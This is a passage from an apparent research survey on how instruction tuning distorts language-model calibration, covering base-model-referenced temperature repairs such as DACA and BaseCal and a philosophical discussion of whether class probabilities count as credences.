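A likely reason for the gains is that ten replies are too few to reveal small amounts of uncertainty. Suppose a tuned model gives its answers to two questions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, with one alternative each. All ten replies will agree 90 per cent of the time on the first question and 99 per cent of the time on the second, so the two usually look the same. At a temperature of 2.4 the probabilities become 0.87 and 0.95, and all ten replies agree only 25 and 58 per cent of the time. The difference was already in the token probabilities, and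 raising the temperature made it large enough to show up in a small sample.

Temperature can change which semantic class is most probable, although it can't change which option letter is. Suppose a model's reply begins with "Canberra" with probability 0.55, "Sydney" with 0.25, and "It's" with 0.20, and that "It's" always leads to Sydney. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26. Canberra is still the most likely single string, but the class probability of Sydney has risen from 0.45 to 0.56. A temperature that corrects the model's confidence can therefore reduce its accuracy when the wrong answer has more wordings than the right one.

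### Rankings that survive

Plaut and colleagues (2025) found that the probabilities chat models give to option letters are miscalibrated but still predict which answers are correct. If a tuned model gives probabilities of 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99 to three groups of answers that are right 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time, its probabilities are far too high but still rank the groups correctly. In this case the information about which answers are more likely to be right has survived tuning, so anyone with a set of marked answers could calibrate the scores by replacing 0.94 with 0.40, 0.97 with 0.60 and 0.99 with 0.80.

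If a score from a tuned model predicts correctness better than chance, some information has survived tuning, but the score doesn't show how much there was before. Finding that out requires a comparison with the base model on the same questions, and even this is hard to interpret because the two models get different questions wrong. For example, if tuning teaches a model all the moderately hard answers, only very easy and very hard questions remain, and ranking those by how likely the model is to be correct is a different task from ranking the original mix.

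Tuning can also damage the ranking itself, as it did for token probabilities in the GRPO runs of *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*.

### Fitting a temperature without marked answers

Marked answers are expensive in fields such as medicine, and a repair that needs them can't show whether the model's own uncertainty was recoverable. Several recent methods use a base model instead, since base models are usually better calibrated. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, introduced one called disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA). It works on multiple-choice questions, in four steps:

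1. Give the same unmarked questions to the base model and the tuned model, and record the probability each gives to every option letter.
2. Keep only the questions on which both models prefer the same letter.
3. Find the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities on those questions closest to the base model's, measured by KL divergence.
4. Apply that temperature to the tuned model on all questions. Its chosen letters stay the same, so accuracy does too.

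The second step is needed because a few questions on which the tuned and base models favor different answers can make the fitted temperature far too high and leave the tuned model underconfident. On a question with two options, if the tuned model gives A a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.6, a temperature of 5.4 makes them match. If the base model gives A only 0.3, no temperature makes them match, because rescaling can't push A below 0.5. The closest match is then an infinite temperature.

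Even if a tuned model's confidence perfectly matched that of a perfectly calibrated base model, some calibration error would remain. Luo and colleagues prove that this error equals the share of questions on which the two models disagree multiplied by the difference in their accuracy on those questions. For example, if they disagree on 30 per cent of questions, and on those the tuned model is right 50 per cent of the time and the base model 30 per cent, the tuned model will be underconfident by 0.06 overall.

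On MMLU, DACA cut the average calibration error of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086 and that of Llama 3 70B from 0.129 to 0.078. Temperature scaling gave 0.097 and 0.084, but it was fitted on only a small set of labelled answers for each subject, so the comparison favours DACA.

DACA also removed most of the error at each stage of tuning. With three models that the research institute Ai2 had tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, Luo and colleagues measured these errors on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions:

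| Stage of tuning | Before DACA | After DACA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 |

The final reward stage added almost nothing to the error here, and the repair worked nearly as well after preference optimization as before it.

Another of their results weakens this apparently strong evidence that tuning only distorts. They repaired GPT-4o, whose base model OpenAI has not released, by using the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B as references. GPT-4o's error on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080 with each of the three. GPT-4o was not tuned from any of them, so the repair can't have recovered what it knew before tuning. The reference seems mainly to supply an estimate of how hard the questions are, which the temperature passes on.

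#### Using the disagreements

Excluding every question on which the tuned and base models disagree loses a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), a separate group despite the shared surname, found in *SupportCal* that a typical tuned model disagreed with its base model on 28.9 per cent of MedMCQA questions and 46.7 per cent of questions in MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems. As they put these questions back, calibration improved until about half were included, then got worse.

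They therefore weight each disagreement, starting with the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice divided by its probability for its own top choice. They multiply this ratio by the average of the same ratio in other pretrained models of similar size. Suppose the base model gives its top choice 0.5 and the tuned model's choice 0.4, a ratio of 0.8. If two other models have ratios of 0.5 and 0.7, the question gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the base model had given the tuned model's choice only 0.05, the weight would have been 0.06. Questions on which the base and tuned models agree keep a weight of 1.

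Across twelve tuned models on MedMCQA, the average error was 0.051, compared with 0.067 for DACA. On MathQA it was 0.057 against 0.078.

The paper also gives the exact condition under which a finite temperature fits best. The average of the tuned model's raw scores for the options, weighted by the base model's probabilities, must be above their unweighted average. This corrects the DACA paper's claim that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an even share. For example, if the tuned model's scores for four options are 10, 9, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05, the tuned model's choice has less than an even share. But the weighted average is 8.3 and the unweighted average is 4.75, so a finite temperature is best. The models have different top choices, but both strongly favor the same two options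 over the others, and calibration can use that overlap.

#### Looking inside the network

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning to find where in the network the two models diverge. It converted the internal state at each layer into probabilities for the answer options, as if the network had stopped there. When the models agreed on the final answer, their probabilities stayed close through the layers, and the tuned model was simply more confident at the end. When they disagreed, their probabilities separated sharply at a particular middle layer.

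This is the most direct evidence that tuning has two different effects. On questions where the answer stayed the same, the tuned model probably retains much of the base model's uncertainty and overstates its confidence late in the computation. Where the answer changed, the tuned model reached it through a different computation, so the base model's uncertainty may not apply.

Their method, Dual-Align, fits a temperature to match the base model in both its final probabilities and how evenly support for the answer is spread over the layers after the split. The second criterion gets more weight when the split is sharper. Dual-Align reduced error from 0.108 to 0.029 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.167 to 0.024 for Qwen2.5 14B, while DACA reduced it to 0.078 and 0.051, respectively. Dual-Align applies one temperature to every question, so it can't correct the two kinds of question differently when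 it is used.

### Asking the base model about the tuned model's answer

DACA, SupportCal and Dual-Align were built for multiple-choice option letters. Luo and colleagues extended DACA to open questions by asking the model whether its own answer was correct and calibrating the probability of "yes", so the model still chooses between two options. *BaseCal* handles free-form answers directly, but it scores individual strings and doesn't group them by meaning.

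Its simpler version, ReEval, feeds the question and the tuned model's answer into the base model. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. The other version, Proj, avoids running the base model. It uses a linear map, trained on questions without labeled answers, to approximate the base model's last internal state from the tuned model's. It then passes the result through the base model's output layer and averages the probabilities of the tuned model's answer tokens as before.

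The table gives calibration errors. "Own score" is the tuned model's average token probability, and the last column uses a temperature fitted on marked answers:

| Tuned model | Questions | Own score | ReEval | Proj | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.090 |
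| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.130 |
| OLMo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.230 | 0.271 | 0.074 |

On TriviaQA, both versions come close to the temperature fitted on marked answers. On Natural Questions, they remove only about half of the error, and fitting the temperature on marked answers works much better.

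ReEval reveals little about what survives in the tuned model, because it relies entirely on the base model. Proj is more informative because, when in use, it gets all its information about the question and answer from the tuned model's last layer. Its errors are at most 0.04 above ReEval's in this table, and it worked about as well on question sets it had not been trained on. The researchers reasonably conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost" in tuning.

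A measure of ranking such as AUROC would make the evidence stronger. The researchers show that accuracy is higher among answers that clear a fixed confidence threshold, but this would probably happen even if the map merely lowered every score, because fewer answers would pass. Average token probability is also a strange measure of confidence. If a base model gives the word "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 and each of five other tokens in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" 0.95, the sentence scores 0.84 and the bare word 0.3, although the model is equally unsure of the city in both.

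### Answers the base model would not have given

A score taken from the base model measures the base model's uncertainty, even when the tuned model wrote the answer. Suppose the base model gives Canberra a probability of 0.3 as Australia's capital and gives Sydney a higher one, while the tuned model has learned the right answer and always gives Canberra. ReEval would score the one-word answer "Canberra" at about 0.3. If the tuned model were right on 80 per cent of questions like this, the score would be 50 percentage points too low, and most of the answers a user discarded because of it would be correct.

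The opposite error is also possible when both models have learned the same popular misconception, because the base model will then assign high confidence to the tuned model's wrong answer.

Apart from the temperature fitted by Lamb and colleagues, none of these repairs was measured on semantic classes. One could build a semantic version by drawing fifty replies from each model, sorting all hundred into classes by meaning, and using the share of the base model's replies that fall in the tuned model's most common class as the tuned model's confidence. Researchers should report the results separately for questions on which the two models have the same most common class and those on which they don't. If the base model's share is calibrated only where the models agree, it isn't a reliable measure of confidence for questions where tuning changed the most common answer.

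The method already works poorly for models that reason. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* took confidence scores from the base versions of five Qwen3 models and applied them to the tuned models' answers. On every model and dataset, these scores were a worse measure of confidence than how often the tuned model's own attempts agreed. This may be because a base model can't reliably judge 624, the answer to the letter problem, without doing the multiplications, whereas the tuned model does them in each attempt.

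## Whether class probabilities are credences

Researchers often call class probabilities a model's "confidence" or "uncertainty", and attempts to recover them after tuning assume that the model still has them in some form. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers usually mean this language literally. Many say they want honest AI systems, and an honest system must report a confidence it really has. Some also warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, which is a concern only if having confidence is different from producing accurate numbers.

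Taken literally, a credence is a psychological state that combines with desires to cause behaviour. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she thinks rain is fairly likely and dislikes getting wet. Many economists instead treat a credence as a number calculated from an agent's choices, whatever goes on inside the agent. Keeling and Street think researchers have the psychological notion in mind. This notion doesn't exclude machines. Functionalist philosophers hold that a state counts as a credence because of what it does, so a network could have one without neurons or consciousness.

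The argument that class probabilities qualify has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A class probability does not depend on the wording of the answer.
2. In base models, class probabilities match how often answers are true.
3. A state with both of these features plays the part of a credence.
4. The class probabilities of base models are therefore credences.

### The case in favour

People have credences in propositions, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, rather than in particular sentences. A class probability also concerns a proposition, because it sums the probabilities of all the sentences that express the same answer. The class probabilities for a single question are also always consistent with each other, because they come from one distribution. If a model names Canberra in 70 per cent of its replies, Sydney in 20 per cent and Melbourne in 10 per cent, then the probability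 that it names a city on the coast is 30 per cent.

The match with truth also needs an explanation, and credences are a natural one. Keeling and Street find a similar argument about spatial reasoning too quick. Some models can move around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because they have degrees of confidence about where things are, but Keeling and Street point out that statistical patterns in language might be enough for the task. Calibration is better evidence of credences than navigation is, because the ability itself comes in degrees. A base model varies its answers more on questions it is more likely to get wrong, which suggests that it has some information about how likely its answers are to be right.

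The training method strengthens the case that class probabilities are credences. An experimenter can find out someone's credence by paying her according to a proper scoring rule. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes one such scheme, in which a person who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her credence is 0.7, she can expect 79 cents if she announces 0.7 and 75 cents if she announces 0.9. Herrmann and Levinstein say that this method doesn't work on language models, because they cannot receive money and might not care about it.

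A defender of the argument could reply that base training needs no payment, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. This helps the argument but isn't enough, because payment gets a person to reveal a credence she already has, whereas training creates the probabilities. Those probabilities might be accurate without revealing any credence behind them.

### Rewording the answer or the question

Keeling and Street doubt that adding up equivalent answers gives a credence. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, one could add up the probabilities of "Yes", "sure", "absolutely" and every other affirmative token. But models also give some probability to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for "yes" and "no" don't sum to 1. Dividing each by their combined total would fix this but ignore tokens such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express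 an attitude to the claim. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, there are two scales of confidence, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine them.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask which class a reply like "probably heads" belongs to. A collapsing function that extracts short answers would put "probably Canberra" in the Canberra class, so a model that wrote "probably Canberra" every time would have a semantic confidence of 1 despite its hedge. This matters little for base models that answer in bare words or numbers, because those answers contain no hedges.

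The premise about wording is secure when the answer is reworded, but not when the question is. A model may give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and Keeling and Street object that any rule for reading off a credence would have to favour one wording arbitrarily. Averaging over paraphrases, as Cox and colleagues did, avoids this, but Keeling and Street would still want an independent reason to think that the average reflects a credence.

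Disagreement between wordings matters because it would let someone exploit the model. A model might give Canberra a probability of 0.70 when asked for Australia's capital, but give "yes" a probability of 0.85 when asked whether Canberra is the capital. If both numbers were credences, the model should accept either 70 or 85 cents, depending on the wording, as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if Canberra is the capital. A bookmaker could then buy the ticket from the model for 70 cents and sell it back for 85, and the model would lose 15 cents whatever the capital is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

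*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives the general formula. If a model assigns probability q to an event, and its stake in that event is s (positive for buying a ticket, negative for selling one), its total payoff is

Σ s × (1 if the event happens, 0 if not, minus q), summed over the bets

A Dutch book exists if some choice of stakes makes the bettor's total payoff negative in every possible outcome. Using two descriptions of the same event, as in the Canberra example, tests whether a model assigns probabilities to events or only to their descriptions.

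Models do badly on tests of this kind. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked models to forecast events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against them. It found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the prompt could make ten times worse. The study tested forecasts that models give on request, and these might be incoherent even if the models' class probabilities are not.

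A more radical objection is that no distribution over strings could be a set of credences. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) gives the example of a language with four sentences: p, not-p, q, and "p or not-p". If p and q each have a probability of 1/4 and not-p has 0, then "p or not-p" has only 1/2, although it is certainly true. The probabilities of all the sentences must sum to 1, so even a certain truth has a probability below 1 if any other sentence has a probability above 0. This is a good reason not to treat the probability of writing a sentence as belief in that sentence. It doesn't count against class probabilities, which compare rival answers to one question. Only one answer can be right, so their probabilities should sum to 1.

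Incoherence alone doesn't show that models lack credences, because people are incoherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree and require only that a system be coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful.

### What calibration shows about a forecaster

If a quiz contestant gets 60 per cent of answers right, a forecaster who assigns each answer a 0.6 probability of being right is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular one. So being calibrated is not enough to have a credence about each answer.

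Base models' class probabilities vary from question to question, unlike this forecaster's. Suppose a second forecaster gives 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.3 for the other half, and is calibrated at both levels. The average confidence is still 0.6, but the Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the constant forecaster, and the AUROC is 0.81 instead of 0.5. Any perfectly calibrated forecaster whose confidences vary separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, because the answers with higher confidence are right more often.

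A good calibration record can also hide what a forecaster thinks. Suppose a forecaster has given a probability of 0.6 nine times and been right five times, and is now certain of the answer to the tenth question. If he says 0.6 again and is right, his record at that level will be exactly six out of ten. If calibration were the only measure of success, he would have a reason to misreport his opinion. Log loss removes this incentive, because saying 0.6 when he is certain adds 0.51 nats to his expected loss. So it matters to the argument that base models become calibrated through log loss and not through training for calibration itself.

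Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a forecaster with coherent probabilities who revises them as evidence arrives expects to be well calibrated. The result seems to support using calibration as a sign of credence, but Dawid considered it damaging to the theory of coherence. Real forecasters often turn out to be poorly calibrated, yet a coherent forecaster must assign probability zero to being so.

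Whether a forecaster is calibrated also depends on the world. In a reply to Dawid, Oakes (1985) showed how to construct, for any given forecaster, weather for which that forecaster is miscalibrated. When the forecast probability of rain is at most one half, the true probability is one half higher. When the forecast is above one half, the true probability is 1 minus the forecast. It then rains on 80 per cent of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 30 per cent of those with a forecast of 0.7, even though the forecaster's beliefs may be entirely coherent. Similarly, a base model that is calibrated on ordinary trivia could be miscalibrated on questions about popular misconceptions.

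Dawid's result also requires that the forecaster learn the outcomes along the way. Someone might know that a coin has either two heads or two tails and think the two equally likely. If she never sees the results, she should give heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss. But she can be certain that her forecasts will be badly calibrated, because heads will come up either every time or never. A base model answering test questions is in a similar position, because its weights are fixed and it isn't told which answers were right.

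Calibration isn't necessary for having credences. People who are right 70 per cent of the time when they feel 90 per cent sure still have credences, and those credences explain why they accept bad bets. Likewise, a tuned model's overconfidence doesn't show that it lacks credences.

#### One uncertain speaker or many certain ones

Class probabilities could be varied and calibrated even if the system producing them had no matching credences. In a crowd of 100 people, 70 might be certain that Australia's capital is Canberra and 30 certain that it is Sydney. If each answer comes from a person picked at random, about 70 per cent of the answers will be Canberra. Over many questions, such shares might match how often the answers are correct, although nobody in the crowd is 70 per cent sure of anything. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) similarly models a language model as a mixture of views, each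 with a probability.

Comparing a base model's sampled answers to answers from a crowd has some basis, because the model learns from the writing of a huge number of people. The comparison fits chain of thought best, because each attempt follows its own reasoning. Immediate answers all come from a single state of the network, so there are no separate speakers until the first word is sampled.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, sampled five passages of reasoning about a single case, then asked several times after each passage for the probability of an event. With Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the passages. So after a model reasons, a credence may belong partly to the individual attempt and not only to the model's weights. If so, the share of attempts that reach a given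 answer summarises several opinions, which fits the finding that this share estimates the reliability of a single attempt.

### Credence about text or about the world

Base training teaches a model to predict text. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.70 as the capital of Australia, it could be uncertain which city is the capital, or it could have a credence near 1 in Canberra and predict that 30 per cent of writers will get it wrong. In the second case, the class probability would be a good forecast of text but a poor measure of the model's credence.

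Wagner and Abend give several examples of this gap. Earlier work found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of a yellow banana. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10 per cent believed that the Earth was flat. A model that matched the survey would answer that the Earth is flat about one time in ten, although the scientific evidence leaves no such doubt.

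*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found an even starker gap between the probability of a sentence and the likelihood of what it describes. Models sometimes gave a higher probability to a sentence in which a brake gives a car a parking ticket, which is impossible, than to one in which an explorer does, which is merely unlikely. "Brake" is more closely related to cars, which suggests that relatedness can outweigh possibility. Under certain conditions, every model tested did worse than chance at this comparison. The study compared the probabilities of sentences, though, and a factual question narrows the range of likely continuations much more.

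Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' conclusion that a system that only predicts text can't believe anything. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, not for true beliefs, yet people form true beliefs in many areas because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Keeping track of which cities are capitals could similarly help a model predict text. The reply shows that a text predictor could have beliefs about the world, but it doesn't show that the model's class probabilities express them.

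Whether they do depends on the writer that the prompt leads the model to imitate. Wagner and Abend express the probability of an answer as

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(f | prompt) × P(f gives this answer), summed over f

where f is a way that a writer might turn beliefs into a reply. One writer might report what she saw, and another might guess the likeliest outcome or try to deceive. The probability of the text matches the probability of the event only if the writer's beliefs are unbiased and she reports them faithfully.

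The survey of base models nearly met both conditions, because the worked examples in its prompts made the text look like an answer key. If a model gives a 0.70 chance that a reliable key lists Canberra as Australia's capital, it should give the same chance that Canberra is the capital. A credence about the text then has the same value as a credence about the world. This match is the best defence of the premise about truth, and it explains why calibration is limited to questions that people mostly answer correctly.

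A problem with this defence is that the class probability depends on the writer the prompt suggests. If the prompt looks like a page from a flat-Earth website, a good text predictor should give "flat" a high probability. Its opinion about the Earth needn't change, just as a novelist's needn't when she writes dialogue for a character. So a class probability can be a credence about the world only when the prompt suggests a truthful, well-informed writer. For other prompts, it's easier to defend as a credence about text.

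Keeling and Street consider whether researchers who call a model confident might mean only that it is confident about which token comes next. They reject this interpretation because researchers describe models as confident in many claims that are not about tokens. Confidence about the next token could still be the more accurate description of a base model.

### What else the number would have to do

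The last premise, that a calibrated and wording-independent state functions as a credence, leaves out most of what credences do. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia will accept some bets and refuse others, and will look it up if the answer matters. A credence also changes with evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models' confidence rose when they were given true evidence but changed inconsistently when the evidence conflicted.

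Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state of a language model is belief-like:

- Accuracy: the state should mostly be right where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and probability, and survive rewording.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work across subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it to produce its output, in the way that an agent relies on beliefs.

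Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. For example, a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could look accurate and coherent on a test of common facts. Herrmann and Levinstein also found that an earlier method for detecting truth inside a network was over 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent accurate when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The method had probably found something that coincided with truth only on the original test.

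By these standards, base models' class probabilities do well on accuracy and fairly well on uniformity, since the same sampling procedure works for trivia and mathematics. They are coherent within a question but may not be across different wordings of it. Use is the hardest standard to apply, because a class probability summarises the replies a model would give and so can't be the state that guides them. If the model has a credence, it must be an internal state that the class probability reflects.

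Keeling and Street accept that sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution avoids arbitrary distortions, because it draws from the distribution the model learned in training. But they find no positive reason to think that the spread of answers reflects a credence. They see this as the main gap, and they leave open whether someone could fill it.

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, published a year later, offers a candidate for the internal state, because it requires the network to have advance information about its own answer. However, a person's prediction of what she will say need not be her opinion of whether it is true. The theory also explains calibration without assuming that the model uses this information for anything except its replies.

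#### One number behind many decisions

The most direct evidence on use comes from Smolin and Wilder, who tested whether a single number per case could predict many different responses. They used three kinds of case:

- whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result

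For each of 500 cases of each kind, a model gave 16 separate outputs, of which three were judgements of probability and 13 were decisions. Some of the decisions were the same choice in different forms. For example, the model might be told to act if the probability exceeded one third, offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one otherwise, or told that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In all three, someone who maximises expected value would act if the probability exceeded one third.

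They then assumed that the model had one hidden degree of belief, z, in each case, and that the chance of acting rose smoothly with z. To test this, they estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly in about 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve them. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined.

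Weaker models were less consistent. They were more likely to act when z was higher, but the value of z at which they acted depended on the form of the question, and they often needed a higher probability to place a bet than to make an equivalent choice. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models can still have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities.

Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well enough, and by that standard the best models have beliefs, at least in these tasks. On the psychological notion that Keeling and Street discuss, a degree of belief must also be a real state that causes the behaviour. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

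Nobody has yet shown that the same model has both calibrated class probabilities and something that acts like a credence. The good evidence of calibration comes from base models, while the good evidence that something acts like a credence comes from instruction-tuned models, whose class probabilities are often overconfident. Smolin and Wilder tested instruction-tuned models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5 and inferred belief from stated probabilities and decisions. They did not measure how often a model gave each answer.

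### Three readings of the change after tuning

Tuning often makes a model give the same answer nearly every time, including when that answer is wrong. There are at least three ways to interpret this.

One reading is that tuning changed the model's credence, so that it really became more certain, like a person who gains confidence from praise. It should then also state high probabilities, accept bets at long odds and stop checking doubtful answers. Some evidence fits this reading. Reasoning models mostly state confidences between 90 and 100 per cent, and tuning made Gemma 3 4B much worse both at judging whether a given answer was true and at choosing an option letter. The reading is wrong if the change affects only how often the model repeats an answer.

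Wagner and Abend argue that the model's credence survives tuning, but that its output now expresses a choice. Someone predicting the tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time does best by always saying heads, even though she isn't certain of heads. Rewarding correct answers likewise favours a model that always gives its best answer. Wagner and Abend therefore call it a "category error" to treat how often a model gives an answer as its confidence in that answer, and then complain that this confidence is too high. They recommend asking the model to state a probability instead.

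The choice reading fits the finding that the most capable tuned models make graded decisions that a single degree of belief can predict. It also fits the repairs that recover useful rankings from tuned models' probabilities, although some of those repairs use information from other sources. It explains less well why stated probabilities are often overconfident too. A stated probability is a report, not a choice between answers, so the need to pick the best answer can't explain its overconfidence. Wagner and Abend accept that these reports are often badly calibrated and attribute this to limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning.

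Wagner and Abend also class question-and-answer prompts with example answers as requests for the best response. Taken strictly, this implies that a base model should concentrate its probability on one answer to such prompts, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that its probabilities were calibrated. Wagner and Abend's case of a writer who reports an outcome they have seen can explain the difference. The writer of an answer key usually knows the answers, so a base model that is predicting what the writer put, and doesn't know the fact itself, can only spread its probability over the possible answers, whereas a tuned model gives its own best answer.

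One reading is that the class probability was never a credence. On this view, a base model forecasts text, and its forecasts match the truth because the text is mostly true. Tuning changes which text the model produces, so the probabilities change, and this need not involve any belief. A base model would support this reading if its class probabilities followed what people write even where its other behaviour showed that it had better information. For example, it might usually repeat a popular myth when asked an ordinary question, but reliably reject the same myth when asked to spot errors and bet accordingly.

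The readings make different predictions about the same lineage of models before and after tuning:

| Reading | Base model: class probabilities predict other decisions | Tuned model: other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The credence changed | Yes | As certain as the repeated answer |
| The credence survived | Yes | Still graded, although the answer rarely varies |
| There was never a credence | No | Not predictable from the base model's class probabilities |

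Researchers could run this test on a family of models with published checkpoints. They would measure class probabilities from repeated answers, then give each model decisions like those of Smolin and Wilder. The base model has not learned to follow instructions, so they would have to present the decisions to it as worked examples. It might then do poorly only because it misunderstood the task, so they should first check that it can make such decisions when the prompt states the probability.

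Further evidence could come from experiments like those Herrmann and Levinstein describe, which alter an internal state that seems to represent truth and check whether the output changes as expected. If altering one state changed both how often a base model answered "Canberra" and which bets it accepted on Canberra, this would be strong evidence that a single credence influenced both. If only the answers changed, the class probability would look more like a forecast of text.

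The choice reading has the best support so far for the most capable tuned models, because their decisions remain graded and coherent. Smaller tuned models may have become both more certain and more inclined to repeat their best guess. Base models' class probabilities are plausibly credences about the world when the prompt resembles a reliable answer key, but we still lack evidence that the models use these probabilities for anything besides answering.
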